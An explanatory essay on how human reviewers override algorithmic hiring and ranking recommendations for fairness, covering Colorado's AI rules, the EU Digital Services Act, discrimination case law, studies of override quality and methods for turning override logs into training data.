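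The employer owes this review only where it is "commercially reasonable". The rules list factors such as the possible harm to the applicant, the cost and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), so it needs to record refusals too.

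### Does the presumption reward disagreement?

An employer benefits when its staff depart from the score, because this is evidence that they used their own judgement. The employer therefore has a reason to record disagreements and perhaps to produce some.

Earlier drafts gave departures even more weight, because a departure avoided the presumption of influence altogether. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that the August version presumed influence only if the output was consistent with the final outcome, and National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes a similar rule in the October version. In the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, seeing the output is enough to trigger the presumption, and a departure is one item of evidence against it.

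Business groups had objected to the treatment of reviewers who agree with the software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that a person may reach the same conclusion as the software from separate evidence. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) describes the same dispute at the October hearing. The objection has some merit, because a careful reviewer who agrees with a good model has no changed decision to show as evidence. But that reviewer can still point to the time spent and the documents read. This evidence would be stronger if the reviewer recorded a judgement before seeing the score.

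How much an employer gains by inventing departures depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose 200 people apply for a post and the employer hires the applicant whom the software ranked third. If filling the vacancy is a single decision, the employer can cite its departure from the ranking in response to any of the 199 people it rejected. It could routinely choose the second or third name whenever the top few were nearly equal, and lose almost nothing by doing so. If there is a separate decision about each applicant, the departure helps only with the applicants ranked first and second, because the other 197 rejections match the ranking. The act defines a consequential decision as one "made about a consumer", which favours treating each applicant separately and makes invented departures much less useful.

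On that reading, the employer also benefits most from showing that it rejected someone the software had favoured, rather than that it accepted someone with a low score, because the duties to explain and review arise when an applicant loses out. If the employer's own manager had replaced A with B, the employer could argue that the software did not influence A's rejection and that A has no right to an explanation or a human review. A person displaced by an override could then have fewer rights than a person rejected because of a low score.

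A swap made in three seconds, with no sign that anyone opened a CV, would be poor evidence of independent judgement. Every recorded departure is also potential evidence in a discrimination case, particularly if departures tend to favour one group. I expect the rules to increase recording much more than they increase disagreement, but nobody has data yet because the act has not taken effect. An employer with vacancies in several states could check by comparing recorded departures in each state before and after January 2027. A rise in Colorado alone, mostly in quick swaps between adjacent candidates, would suggest that staff were making swaps to create evidence of independent judgement. Engineers should then keep those swaps out of training data.

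### Content platforms and the Digital Services Act

In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the recommenders that Colorado excludes. It requires a platform to give a creator or seller a statement of reasons when the platform removes or demotes an item, or suspends an account, because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The platform must state the facts and the rule behind the decision, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision.

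People then have at least six months to complain, free of charge. If a complaint is well founded, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform can't rely on software alone to decide them. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. Small companies are exempt from the complaint and reversal-reporting duties. Other platforms continually record reversals under the DSA, each linked to an original decision and a stated ground.

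These records contain little about ordinary ranking. A creator whose video is ranked fourteenth because the model predicts few clicks has not broken any rule, so the platform does not have to give a statement of reasons. The same is probably true of a creator who loses a place because a reviewer promoted someone else to make the ranking fairer. Users get general information instead. Platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms, and very large ones, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling.

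Very large platforms must also assess the risks their recommenders pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and keep the supporting documents for three years. A pattern of fairness overrides would be useful in that assessment, but the DSA does not require platforms to log individual overrides. Researchers studying unfair ranking through DSA complaints would mostly find disputes about removed posts and closed accounts.

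### When a correction may itself be unlawful

A person displaced by an override can bring a claim against the employer. The risk depends largely on whether the reviewer objected to a criterion, such as the career break, or favoured B because B is a woman. The table below assumes that A is a man and simplifies the law on both sides.

| Correction | EU | US federal employment law |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore career breaks for every applicant | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
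| Restore B because the software misread B's experience | Lawful | Lawful |
| Prefer B to an equally qualified A because few women hold such posts | Sometimes lawful, after an individual assessment | Risky; possible only under a narrow affirmative action plan |
| Add 0.6 to every woman's score | Very likely unlawful | Unlawful if the score comes from an employment test |

The EU's Court of Justice set the limit in the third row in a series of cases about public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule from Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a less qualified candidate. Software that breaks every tie in favour of women looks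 like the Bremen rule. A reviewer who considers both people individually has a better defence, provided that A and B are equally qualified and women are under-represented. The AI Act lets a company process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias in a system, but it does not authorise the company to prefer individuals because of their ethnicity.

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991 it has also expressly barred them from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on these grounds. Games such as those pymetrics used seem to count as employment tests. It is less clear that a ranking built from CVs does, but raising one group's scores in such a ranking would still risk breaching the general ban.

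*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) comes closest to an override made after the scores are in. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because hardly any Black candidates would have qualified for promotion. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the candidates who had passed. To justify discarding the results, the city needed a strong basis in evidence that using them would have made it liable for discrimination. The gap on the slate of ten is statistically weak and falls far short of that standard. The court did say that employers may consider, while designing a test, how to give everyone a fair opportunity. An employer therefore takes less legal risk by ending the penalty for career breaks before the next vacancy than by reordering the current slate by sex.

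The Supreme Court has allowed some preferences. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it upheld the promotion of a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75, under a plan to correct a marked imbalance in jobs traditionally held by men. The Court has not overruled *Johnson*, but in *Ames* (2025) it confirmed that members of majority groups face no higher burden when they claim discrimination. Federal age discrimination law, by contrast, protects workers aged 40 and over and, since *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), has allowed employers to favour older workers over younger ones, although state law may forbid this.

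A 2025 executive order directed US federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral criterion harms one group more than another. The order did not repeal the law, so applicants can still sue over disparate impact. An American employer now faces less federal pressure to correct the career-break penalty, but it is as liable as before if it does so by preferring women.

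The reason recorded in the override log can decide such a case. "Same experience as A apart from a 14-month break, irrelevant here" describes a criterion that the reviewer could also apply to a man. "We need another woman on this list" would be direct evidence for A. But a neutral note does not settle the case, because A's lawyer could ask for the rest of the log and check whether the same reviewer ever disregarded a man's career break.

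## How reliable are reviewers' fairness judgements?

When reviewer R-07 decided that B's career break should not count, nobody could look up whether that was right. Researchers have therefore measured the quality of overrides mainly where decisions have visible results, such as a missed court date or a sale. They have studied fairness more directly in experiments, where they can set the system's bias in advance.

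### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, software scored the risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judge saw both the scores and the recommendation but could ignore them. Judges detained 12% of the defendants the software recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

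Counting what went wrong afterwards is not enough to judge these overrides. A strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

If a judge released 80% of defendants, those defendants are compared with the 80% whom the algorithm rated lowest risk. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but wanted to release fewer people would score zero. A positive score means the judge was worse than the algorithm at identifying risky defendants.

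The other difficulty is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when free. For all defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate and extended the line to the point where everyone is released. Other ways of drawing the line gave similar results.

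On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of all the judges did worse than a lottery releasing the same number of people, although this estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The study also measured racial fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so most judges' poor results do not seem to come from a greater concern for racial equality.

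### What set the better judges apart

The researchers compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with all the others, whom they treated as the better group. This group is therefore larger than the 10% and includes some doubtful cases. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar kinds of defendants. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation and a law degree made no significant difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

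The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these were weak predictors of risk. They were easier on defendants charged with violence against an adult, although that charge predicted misconduct. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the weaker judges gave more weight to a defendant's race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

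The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the case. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

The 90% figure comes from overrides about risk, so it can't be used as an error rate for fairness overrides. Bail judges have one lawful aim and the court finds out whether a released defendant came back, whereas recruiters have several aims and Jobindex doesn't know who got the job. The more useful lesson for recommenders is that people doing the same work can differ greatly in skill, and neither their seniority nor how often they override shows it. There is some support for this in hiring research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and colleagues, in which managers who more often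 overrode recommendations made worse hires.

### When the advice is biased

Automation bias could cause reviewers to miss the cases that fairness overrides are meant to catch. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this by asking 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, some using simulated language models that favoured one race. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Participants who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that those with a biased AI followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor were sometimes swayed.

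The candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to resist the advice. This makes the result close to a worst case, but near-ties are common around the cut-off of a slate. In the example, tenth and eleventh place are only 0.1 apart.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a larger experiment with professionals, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had more than 500 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. These people became the "applicants", and their results showed how good a worker or borrower each would have been.

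In 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking then acted as employers or lenders. Each chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The researchers divided the participants into three groups:

| Group | People | Choices on average |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women and Germans |
| "Fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality | 474 | No gender bias; nationality bias remained |
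| "Generic" AI, which favoured men and, less strongly, Germans | 477 | Favoured men and Germans |

The researchers had told the last group that the AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The AI still influenced them despite the warning.

Yet the participants did not always follow the AI. When it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

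Reviewers who seldom follow a system's advice can still produce biased results, because changing only a few choices in every hundred skews the total if the changes all go in the same direction. An employer in Colorado could cite frequent departures from the score as evidence of independent judgement even as its shortlists became more biased in the same direction as the software.

Participants had also stated their preferences beforehand. Those who preferred men or Germans chose them more often in all three groups, and the effect was about as strong with the fair AI as with no AI. So people overrode the fair system partly to follow their own preferences, although the system did not make their bias worse. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override,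 and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

The Jobindex recruiters, by contrast, made the selection more even between women and men. Kaya and Bogers found that the ratio of women's to men's selection rates rose from 0.650 among the candidates whose summaries recruiters saw to 0.743 among those they clicked on and 0.791 among those they contacted. They think closer scrutiny produced the more even result. Candidates' interest did not seem to suffer, since jobs with more balanced lists received, if anything, slightly more positive replies.

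Jobindex hid applicants' gender, while the Commission's experiment showed it on screen and, with the generic AI, gave a grade for it. Seeing gender makes a preference for men much easier to act on, though neither study tested whether hiding it explains their different results.

Recruiters at Jobindex also seemed much more alike than the bail judges. Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance. That figure may understate how much they differ, because they contacted about 23 people per job, so the gender balance for a single job varies widely by chance.

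### Finding the disadvantaged group

Some reviewers look for patterns across many recommendations instead of correcting one slate. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard called FairAware for this purpose and tested it with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard displays four fairness measures for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases related to age, gender and language fluency so they could check participants' answers.

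Participants chose an attribute, such as gender, and had to name the group that fared worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right. Another 14 gave unclear answers, usually naming the attribute instead of the group, and 14 were wrong or didn't know. This is a modest result, since the tool's main page lists the three groups with the worst scores.

The participants also took a test of their understanding of the measures. The median score was 40% before using the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Neither score predicted who would find the disadvantaged group, but time spent on the task did. Participants' confidence in their understanding correlated with their familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) but only weakly with their test scores (0.26). The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers, and their years of experience made no difference.

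So a reviewer can flag the right group without being able to explain what is wrong. In an override log, the flag may be more reliable than the entry for the standard that the system supposedly broke. But the participants were new to the tool, spent about 17 minutes on its tasks and were not dealing with real applicants. The link with time doesn't prove that slowing reviewers down would help, since careful people may take longer.

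### What disagreement means

Suppose that ten reviewers compare A and B, and six call the difference in their scores unfair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, offer a way to think about such splits. They treat a person's prediction as the product of three things:

prediction = g(recorded facts, private information, noise)

Reviewers base their judgements on recorded facts, which the software also has, and on private information, which is relevant knowledge that only the reviewer has. Noise also affects the judgement. It includes anything that influences the reviewer without being informative, such as tiredness. A fairness judgement depends on the reviewer's standard of fairness as well, for example, whether they think a career break should count.

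Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, found differences of this kind among 26 people without AI expertise. Each worked with data on 1,000 credit applicants, choosing which characteristics to check for unfairness, how to measure it and how large a gap to accept. The law protects only two of the 20 characteristics in the data, age and gender, but participants wanted to check many others. They used different measures for different characteristics, and some preferred to design their own. The gaps they would accept varied but were generally smaller than those experts allow. Participants explained their reasoning aloud as they worked, so their choices were deliberate. However, each took part in only one session, so the study doesn't show how stable their views were.

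A platform can check whether reviewers' judgements are stable by showing them the same pair again a few weeks later, with incidental details changed. If six reviewers always say "unfair" and four always say "fair", everyone gives the same answer twice. If all ten are undecided and say "unfair" with a probability of 60% each time, a reviewer will repeat an answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A single round can't distinguish these cases, because both typically produce a split of about six to four.

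| Result of the repeat test | Likely source of disagreement | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers contradict their own earlier answers | Noise | Collect more judgements per case |
| Answers are stable, but converge once everyone has the same documents | Private information | Share the documents and record them |
| Answers are stable and still differ | Standards of fairness | Have whoever sets company policy decide |

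A majority vote is a poor way to settle the last kind of disagreement. It would treat six opinions about career breaks as a fact about B, and hide that four reviewers had consistently applied a different standard.

Noise can also cause unfairness, because it doesn't always cancel out. When the bail judges heard about an unrelated violent crime, their release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants.

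### Choosing reviewers, or choosing overrides

The bail study gives some reason to select reviewers by their record. Among 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of the period correlated at 0.64 with performance in the second, after allowing for statistical noise. But the court did not remove weak judges or limit their overrides, so nobody has tested whether selection would have improved its decisions. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the researchers found most individual estimates too imprecise to identify good judges reliably.

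A company could get a clearer measure by planting test cases. If its policy is to ignore career breaks, it can show reviewers two copies of a CV, one with a career break added and a lower score, and see who objects. A reviewer who catches 35 of 50 such cases has a success rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That is precise enough to identify very poor reviewers but not to rank the good ones. The method works only for standards the company has already settled.

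Verheyden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who show that they understand the fairness measures. They did not test this weighting, and in their data, understanding the measures did not predict who found the disadvantaged group. Understanding may matter more in harder tasks, such as choosing between measures that conflict.

The strongest test of any selection method comes from online retail and concerns overrides rather than reviewers. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two field experiments at Zalando, a fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. An algorithm sets the discount on each product, and managers who follow fashion trends can change it. The company estimated how good each override was from the difference between the profit margins it predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price.

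The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only overrides that the company expected to do badly. Blocking them raised profits, and the overrides predicted to do worst did turn out worst. The second covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue fell and profits did not change significantly, partly because the experiment also blocked overrides that had been raising profits. Blocking only the overrides predicted to do badly again seemed to help, but this time the effect was not statistically significant.

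So a company can sometimes predict which overrides will be good and keep only those. This is harder for fairness, because Zalando could check its predictions against actual profits, and fairness has no such figure. Zalando also used its own forecasts to evaluate the managers' prices. If a job platform used its ranking model this way, it would reject R-07's swap because B scored only 1.4, which is the score R-07 was disputing. The filter would need independent evidence, such as B's score with the career break filled in.

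### Panels and judging before seeing the score

None of these studies tested whether a panel makes better fairness overrides than one person. In principle, if three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority decision will be right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 35% of the time. A panel therefore helps only if its members are usually right. It also helps less if they have all seen the same score, because they may then make the same mistake.

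Seeing a system's score can influence reviewers, which is one reason to collect their judgements before revealing it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that tools giving judges such recommendations have had modest effects at most across bail and sentencing as a whole, so the influence may be concentrated in close calls.

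Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation lets judges share the blame for mistakes with the algorithm. If so, a reviewer who has already formed an opinion might still abandon it after seeing the score. These experiments compared people who received advice with people who did not. They did not test asking people for a judgement, showing them the score and asking again. First judgements may also be unfair, since the professionals who worked without AI in the Commission's experiment favoured women and Germans.

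Wilson and colleagues tested a way to prepare reviewers by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés. The test measures how quickly a person links social groups with particular ideas. Taking it first made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. The study does not show whether the effect would last through months of routine screening.

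Greater public scrutiny has had less encouraging results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Shortly before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A company that publicly criticises reviewers for bad overrides, but never for leaving an unfair slate alone, may likewise get fewer overrides without getting better ones.

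## How does an override become training data?

The record of R-07's swap contains a change and a reason, but no label that a recommender could learn from directly. Engineers can use that record in six main ways.

| Route | What the swap becomes |
|---|---|
| Label reversal | B, with the label changed from "unsuitable" to "suitable" |
| Pairwise preference | "B should rank above A" |
| Counterfactual copies | Two versions of B's CV with the same label |
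| Reward model | "The slate with B is fairer than the slate with A" |
| Override prediction | A slate with the label "overridden" |
| Permanent test | A check on every new model, kept out of training |

All six assume that the engineers have already used the reason codes to set aside overrides that had nothing to do with fairness.

### Reversing the label

By 2012, Kamiran and Calders had published a method in which an algorithm changed selected training labels to make a model less discriminatory. In later versions, people choose the cases. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, trained a credit model on 70,000 loan applications and showed its decisions on 1,000 others to 58 people without AI expertise, who marked decisions as fair or unfair. The researchers then

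1. reversed the outcome of each decision that a participant had marked unfair;
2. added these cases to the original training data;
3. adjusted the weights so that the feedback and the original data contributed equally;
4. retrained the model, with mixed effects on fairness.

The method assumes that an unfair decision is also an inaccurate prediction. The original labels recorded which borrowers had difficulty paying, so reversing a rejection trains the model as if the applicant would have repaid. But the participant may have meant only that the model used a bad criterion, such as car ownership, and the reversed label does not record which one. Of the 49 people who also adjusted how much each characteristic should count, 39 changed the weight for owning a car, cutting it by 63% on average.

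The researchers also tried applying these weights in training. In XGBoost, the software they used, the weights affect how often training considers a characteristic, so a lower weight does not directly limit that characteristic's influence. Everyone saw the list of applications in the same order, so many participants judged the same ones. If two people disagree about an application, the training set contains two copies of it with opposite labels.

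Label reversal suits a candidate recommender even less. At Jobindex, an applicant nobody contacted has no label to reverse, so engineers would have to invent a positive reply. The new label would also contain no information about A, so retraining might raise both scores and leave B in fourteenth place.

### Turning the swap into a preference

A pairwise preference records only that one applicant should rank above another. Bradley and Terry published the underlying model in 1952, and Microsoft researchers used it to train search rankings in 2005. It converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

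P(B above A) = σ(s_B − s_A), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training then reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(s_B − s_A)

With scores of 1.4 for B and 2.0 for A, σ(−0.6) is about 0.354 and the loss is about 1.04. The slope of the loss is −0.646 with respect to B's score and +0.646 with respect to A's, so training raises B's score and lowers A's by the same amount. A step of one tenth of the slope moves B's score to 1.465 and A's to 1.935, which reduces the loss to 0.96.

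This is not quite what R-07 asked for. A's score falls, although R-07 wrote "No objection to A". The loss also keeps falling after the scores draw level: it is 0.69 when they are equal and 0.44 when B is 0.6 ahead. Repeated training would therefore put B well above A, whereas R-07's standard was that similar applicants should score alike. An engineer who reads that field in the log can set the target probability to 50%:

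loss = −½ log σ(s_B − s_A) − ½ log σ(s_A − s_B)

This version is lowest when the two scores are equal.

R-07 never compared B with the applicants in eleventh to thirteenth place, so if software added three more preferences for B over them, those would be guesses.

### If the career break was not the cause

A model calculates scores from the features of each application, so training on the pair changes the weights of those features. Suppose that A and B differ in only two recorded features: B has a career break, and B's last employer was a charity. Suppose too that the model simply adds up a weight for each feature. Training until the scores are equal gives these results:

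| Real cause of the gap | Weights before (break, charity) | Weights after (break, charity) |
|---|---|---|
| Career break | −0.6, 0 | −0.3, +0.3 |
| Charity employer | 0, −0.6 | +0.3, −0.3 |

A and B differ in both career breaks and charity work, so training on this pair splits the correction equally between the two features. If charity work was the real cause, the model now gives a bonus for career breaks, which it never penalised, and still penalises charity work. Even if R-07 was right, half the penalty for breaks remains. Either way, A and B now have equal scores, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Engineers can avoid much of this by rescoring B with the career break filled in before they train, and by collecting pairs that differ in only one of the two features.

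In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show how large this effect can be in language models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that applies the pairwise loss to the model's own probabilities. They added signatures to the answers in a training set and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured certain names. In the smaller of their two main models, the probability of signing with a woman's name rose from about 0.5 to 0.96 after DPO.

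Their remedy adds a term for each annotator's bias. In the notation of the example, it is:

loss = −log σ(s_B − s_A + θ_k(g_B − g_A))

Here g is 1 for an applicant with a career break and 0 otherwise, and θ_k is how strongly reviewer k favours such applicants. The extra term removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured names. It works only for attributes that the engineers specify, so bias on any other attribute stays in the model.

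For fairness overrides, this remedy could remove the correction. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes can show whether one annotator favours an attribute more than another does, but not whether the attribute deserves a higher score or all the annotators share a bias. By default, their method keeps the original model's treatment of the attribute. If every reviewer raised applicants with career breaks because the model penalised them unfairly, the method would attribute the pattern to the reviewers and keep the penalty. Someone would have to choose a different target, which can't be inferred from the votes. The proof also requires reviewers to have judged some of the same pairs, which is unlikely if each slate goes to one person.

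*DynamicPO* (2026) describes how developers adapt DPO to recommenders built on language models. In *UFO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that pairwise training gives little control over how a whole group fares, because each comparison involves only two items. In a test with films, they found that fine-tuning on recommendation data mostly reinforced the language model's existing genre preferences. Their method instead alternates between two roles. One learns to tell the system's recommendations from a fair set, and the other adjusts the system until the two are hard to tell apart. They define a fair set as one in which each genre's share matches its share of users' past choices. This definition is reasonable for films, but in hiring it would preserve the results of past exclusion.

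### Adding copies that differ in one attribute

By 2018, researchers were swapping gendered words in training text so that language models would rely on them less. For B, this would mean copying B's CV with a man's name and pronouns, giving both versions the same label and adding them to the training data. This helps if the model uses sex directly. *ConFit v2* (2025), a paper on a system for matching résumés to jobs, reports that putting gender back into the training data, where men had submitted 72% of the résumés, widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 6–10%.

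But B's male copy has the same career break. If the model penalises breaks, the two versions get equally low scores and the training changes nothing. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found a similar problem in software that classifies people in photographs as blond or not. They edited the photographs to change each person's apparent sex and trained the software on both versions.

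| Training method | Answers that changed with apparent sex | Gap in error rates between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 10.26% | 47.10 points |
| Edited copies added | 4.65% | 44.71 points |
| Penalty for different answers | 2.53% | 51.01 points |

The model became more consistent for each individual, but the gap between the groups barely changed or grew. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlate with sex in the photographs but weren't edited.

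Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, point out that changing an applicant's race while keeping the postcode may describe a person who hardly ever occurs in real data. For credit, they instead match each applicant to a real one from the other group with similar finances and the same repayment outcome. This requires someone to decide which features are relevant, and in hiring that would reopen the dispute about career breaks.

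Text needs careful editing too. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) changes gendered wording in job titles, profiles and work histories. The edits depend on the language, and people had to check that the edits changed nothing else. According to the paper, other attributes would probably be much harder to swap.

Shops and video platforms have a further problem because their data are mostly records of behaviour. One earlier approach invented records of behaviour for users, assuming that different groups have similar tastes. According to *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025), this distorted users' preferences, made the recommendations much less useful and improved fairness only a little.

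### Training a reward model

A reward model learns to score outputs as people would, and developers use its scores to train another model or re-rank its outputs. For a recommender, reviewers could compare the slate containing A with the one containing B and say which is fairer. The reward model would learn from these answers through the pairwise loss. It could then score millions of slates that reviewers have no time to read, but any mistake it picked up would affect all of them.

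*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared eight leading reward models for language and found widespread unfairness between groups. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a penalty during training:

total loss = pairwise loss + λ × (gap between groups beyond the permitted limit)

The training process raises λ while the gap is too large. The researchers tested three small language models on questions that lack the information needed for an answer and invite a stereotyped one. With the best of three fairness constraints for each model, the bias score fell from 14.73 to 6.81, from 11.91 to 9.01 and from 11.44 to 8.04, with little or no loss of accuracy. They also proved that a language model tuned with the constrained reward will be no less fair than one tuned with an ordinary reward, apart from a small margin of error.

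The result depends on the constraints' definition of a gap, which is a difference between groups in how well the reward model matches human preferences. Suppose reviewers rank women below equally qualified men in 30% of comparisons. A reward model could copy those choices, match the reviewers equally well for both sexes, and pass. The constraints therefore can't replace a check on the reviewers' judgements.

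Another option is to give skilled reviewers more influence. Singh, Gupta and colleagues propose this in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) for doctors and nurses who override treatment recommendations. They work for a company that develops such software and have not yet published a validation. Their loss function multiplies the difference between two scores by a number that rises with the clinician's estimated skill. They estimate skill from how well the reward model predicts the clinician's decisions, and they train that model mainly on the decisions of clinicians it rates as skilled.

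Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, and check the final model against what happened to patients. A judgement about fairness has no such outcome to check against, so the same procedure could favour reviewers who happen to agree with the model. A company would do better to estimate reviewers' skill from planted CVs for which its policy gives a known answer.

### Predicting which recommendations people will override

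Engineers can also train a second model to predict overrides. It learns from the whole log, including the slates reviewers accepted, and estimates the chance that a reviewer will change a new slate. The company can then send reviewers the slates most likely to be changed, or change those slates before anyone sees them.

Software in Alibaba's warehouses tells workers which box to use. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they knew of a better solution and sometimes because the instructions were hard to follow exactly. The researchers predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and changed those instructions beforehand, which reduced switching. Anticipating both kinds of departure can help a warehouse, but a job platform that anticipates its reviewers' decisions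 may reproduce their prejudices.

High accuracy can be misleading when a model predicts overrides. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*, a medical review, describes a model that predicted with 91–96% accuracy which drug alerts doctors would override. Singh and colleagues cite research that found override rates of 46–96% across studies of such alerts. Where doctors override 96% of alerts, a program that always predicted an override would be 96% accurate. At Alibaba's override rate, a program that never predicted one would be right 94.2% of the time. It is more informative to report what share of real overrides the model catches and what share of its predicted overrides are correct.

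A predicted override is also weak evidence that a recommendation is bad. The medical review warns that a model that predicts overrides may remove some alerts that matter. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites evidence that whether people accept or reject advice depends largely on their confidence in their own judgement. A model trained on the override log might therefore mainly reflect R-07's confidence. I'd use such a model to choose cases for review, alongside a random sample, and not to rewrite slates automatically.

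### Keeping some cases as permanent tests

Engineers can keep a counterexample out of training and use it to test every new model. For B, the model would score the CV with the career break and again with the gap filled in, and would fail if the scores differed by more than, say, 0.1. If the engineers had trained on B's case, a pass might show only that the model had learned that case. They should store both CVs and the policy behind the test, so that someone can retire the test if the policy changes.

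*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) has a suitable design. It changes one demographic signal in a CV, either by stating the attribute at the top or by changing the name, then rescores that CV within the original group of applicants and keeps the other scores fixed. On a slate of ten, this would show whether the change moves the applicant across the cut-off. If the software's scores vary slightly between runs, testers should also rescore the unchanged CV several times to see how much of the movement is noise.

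Language models can write more test CVs, but *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns against using the same family of models to write and score them. A model may give higher scores to CVs written in its own style, and testers could mistake that for bias or miss real bias because of it.

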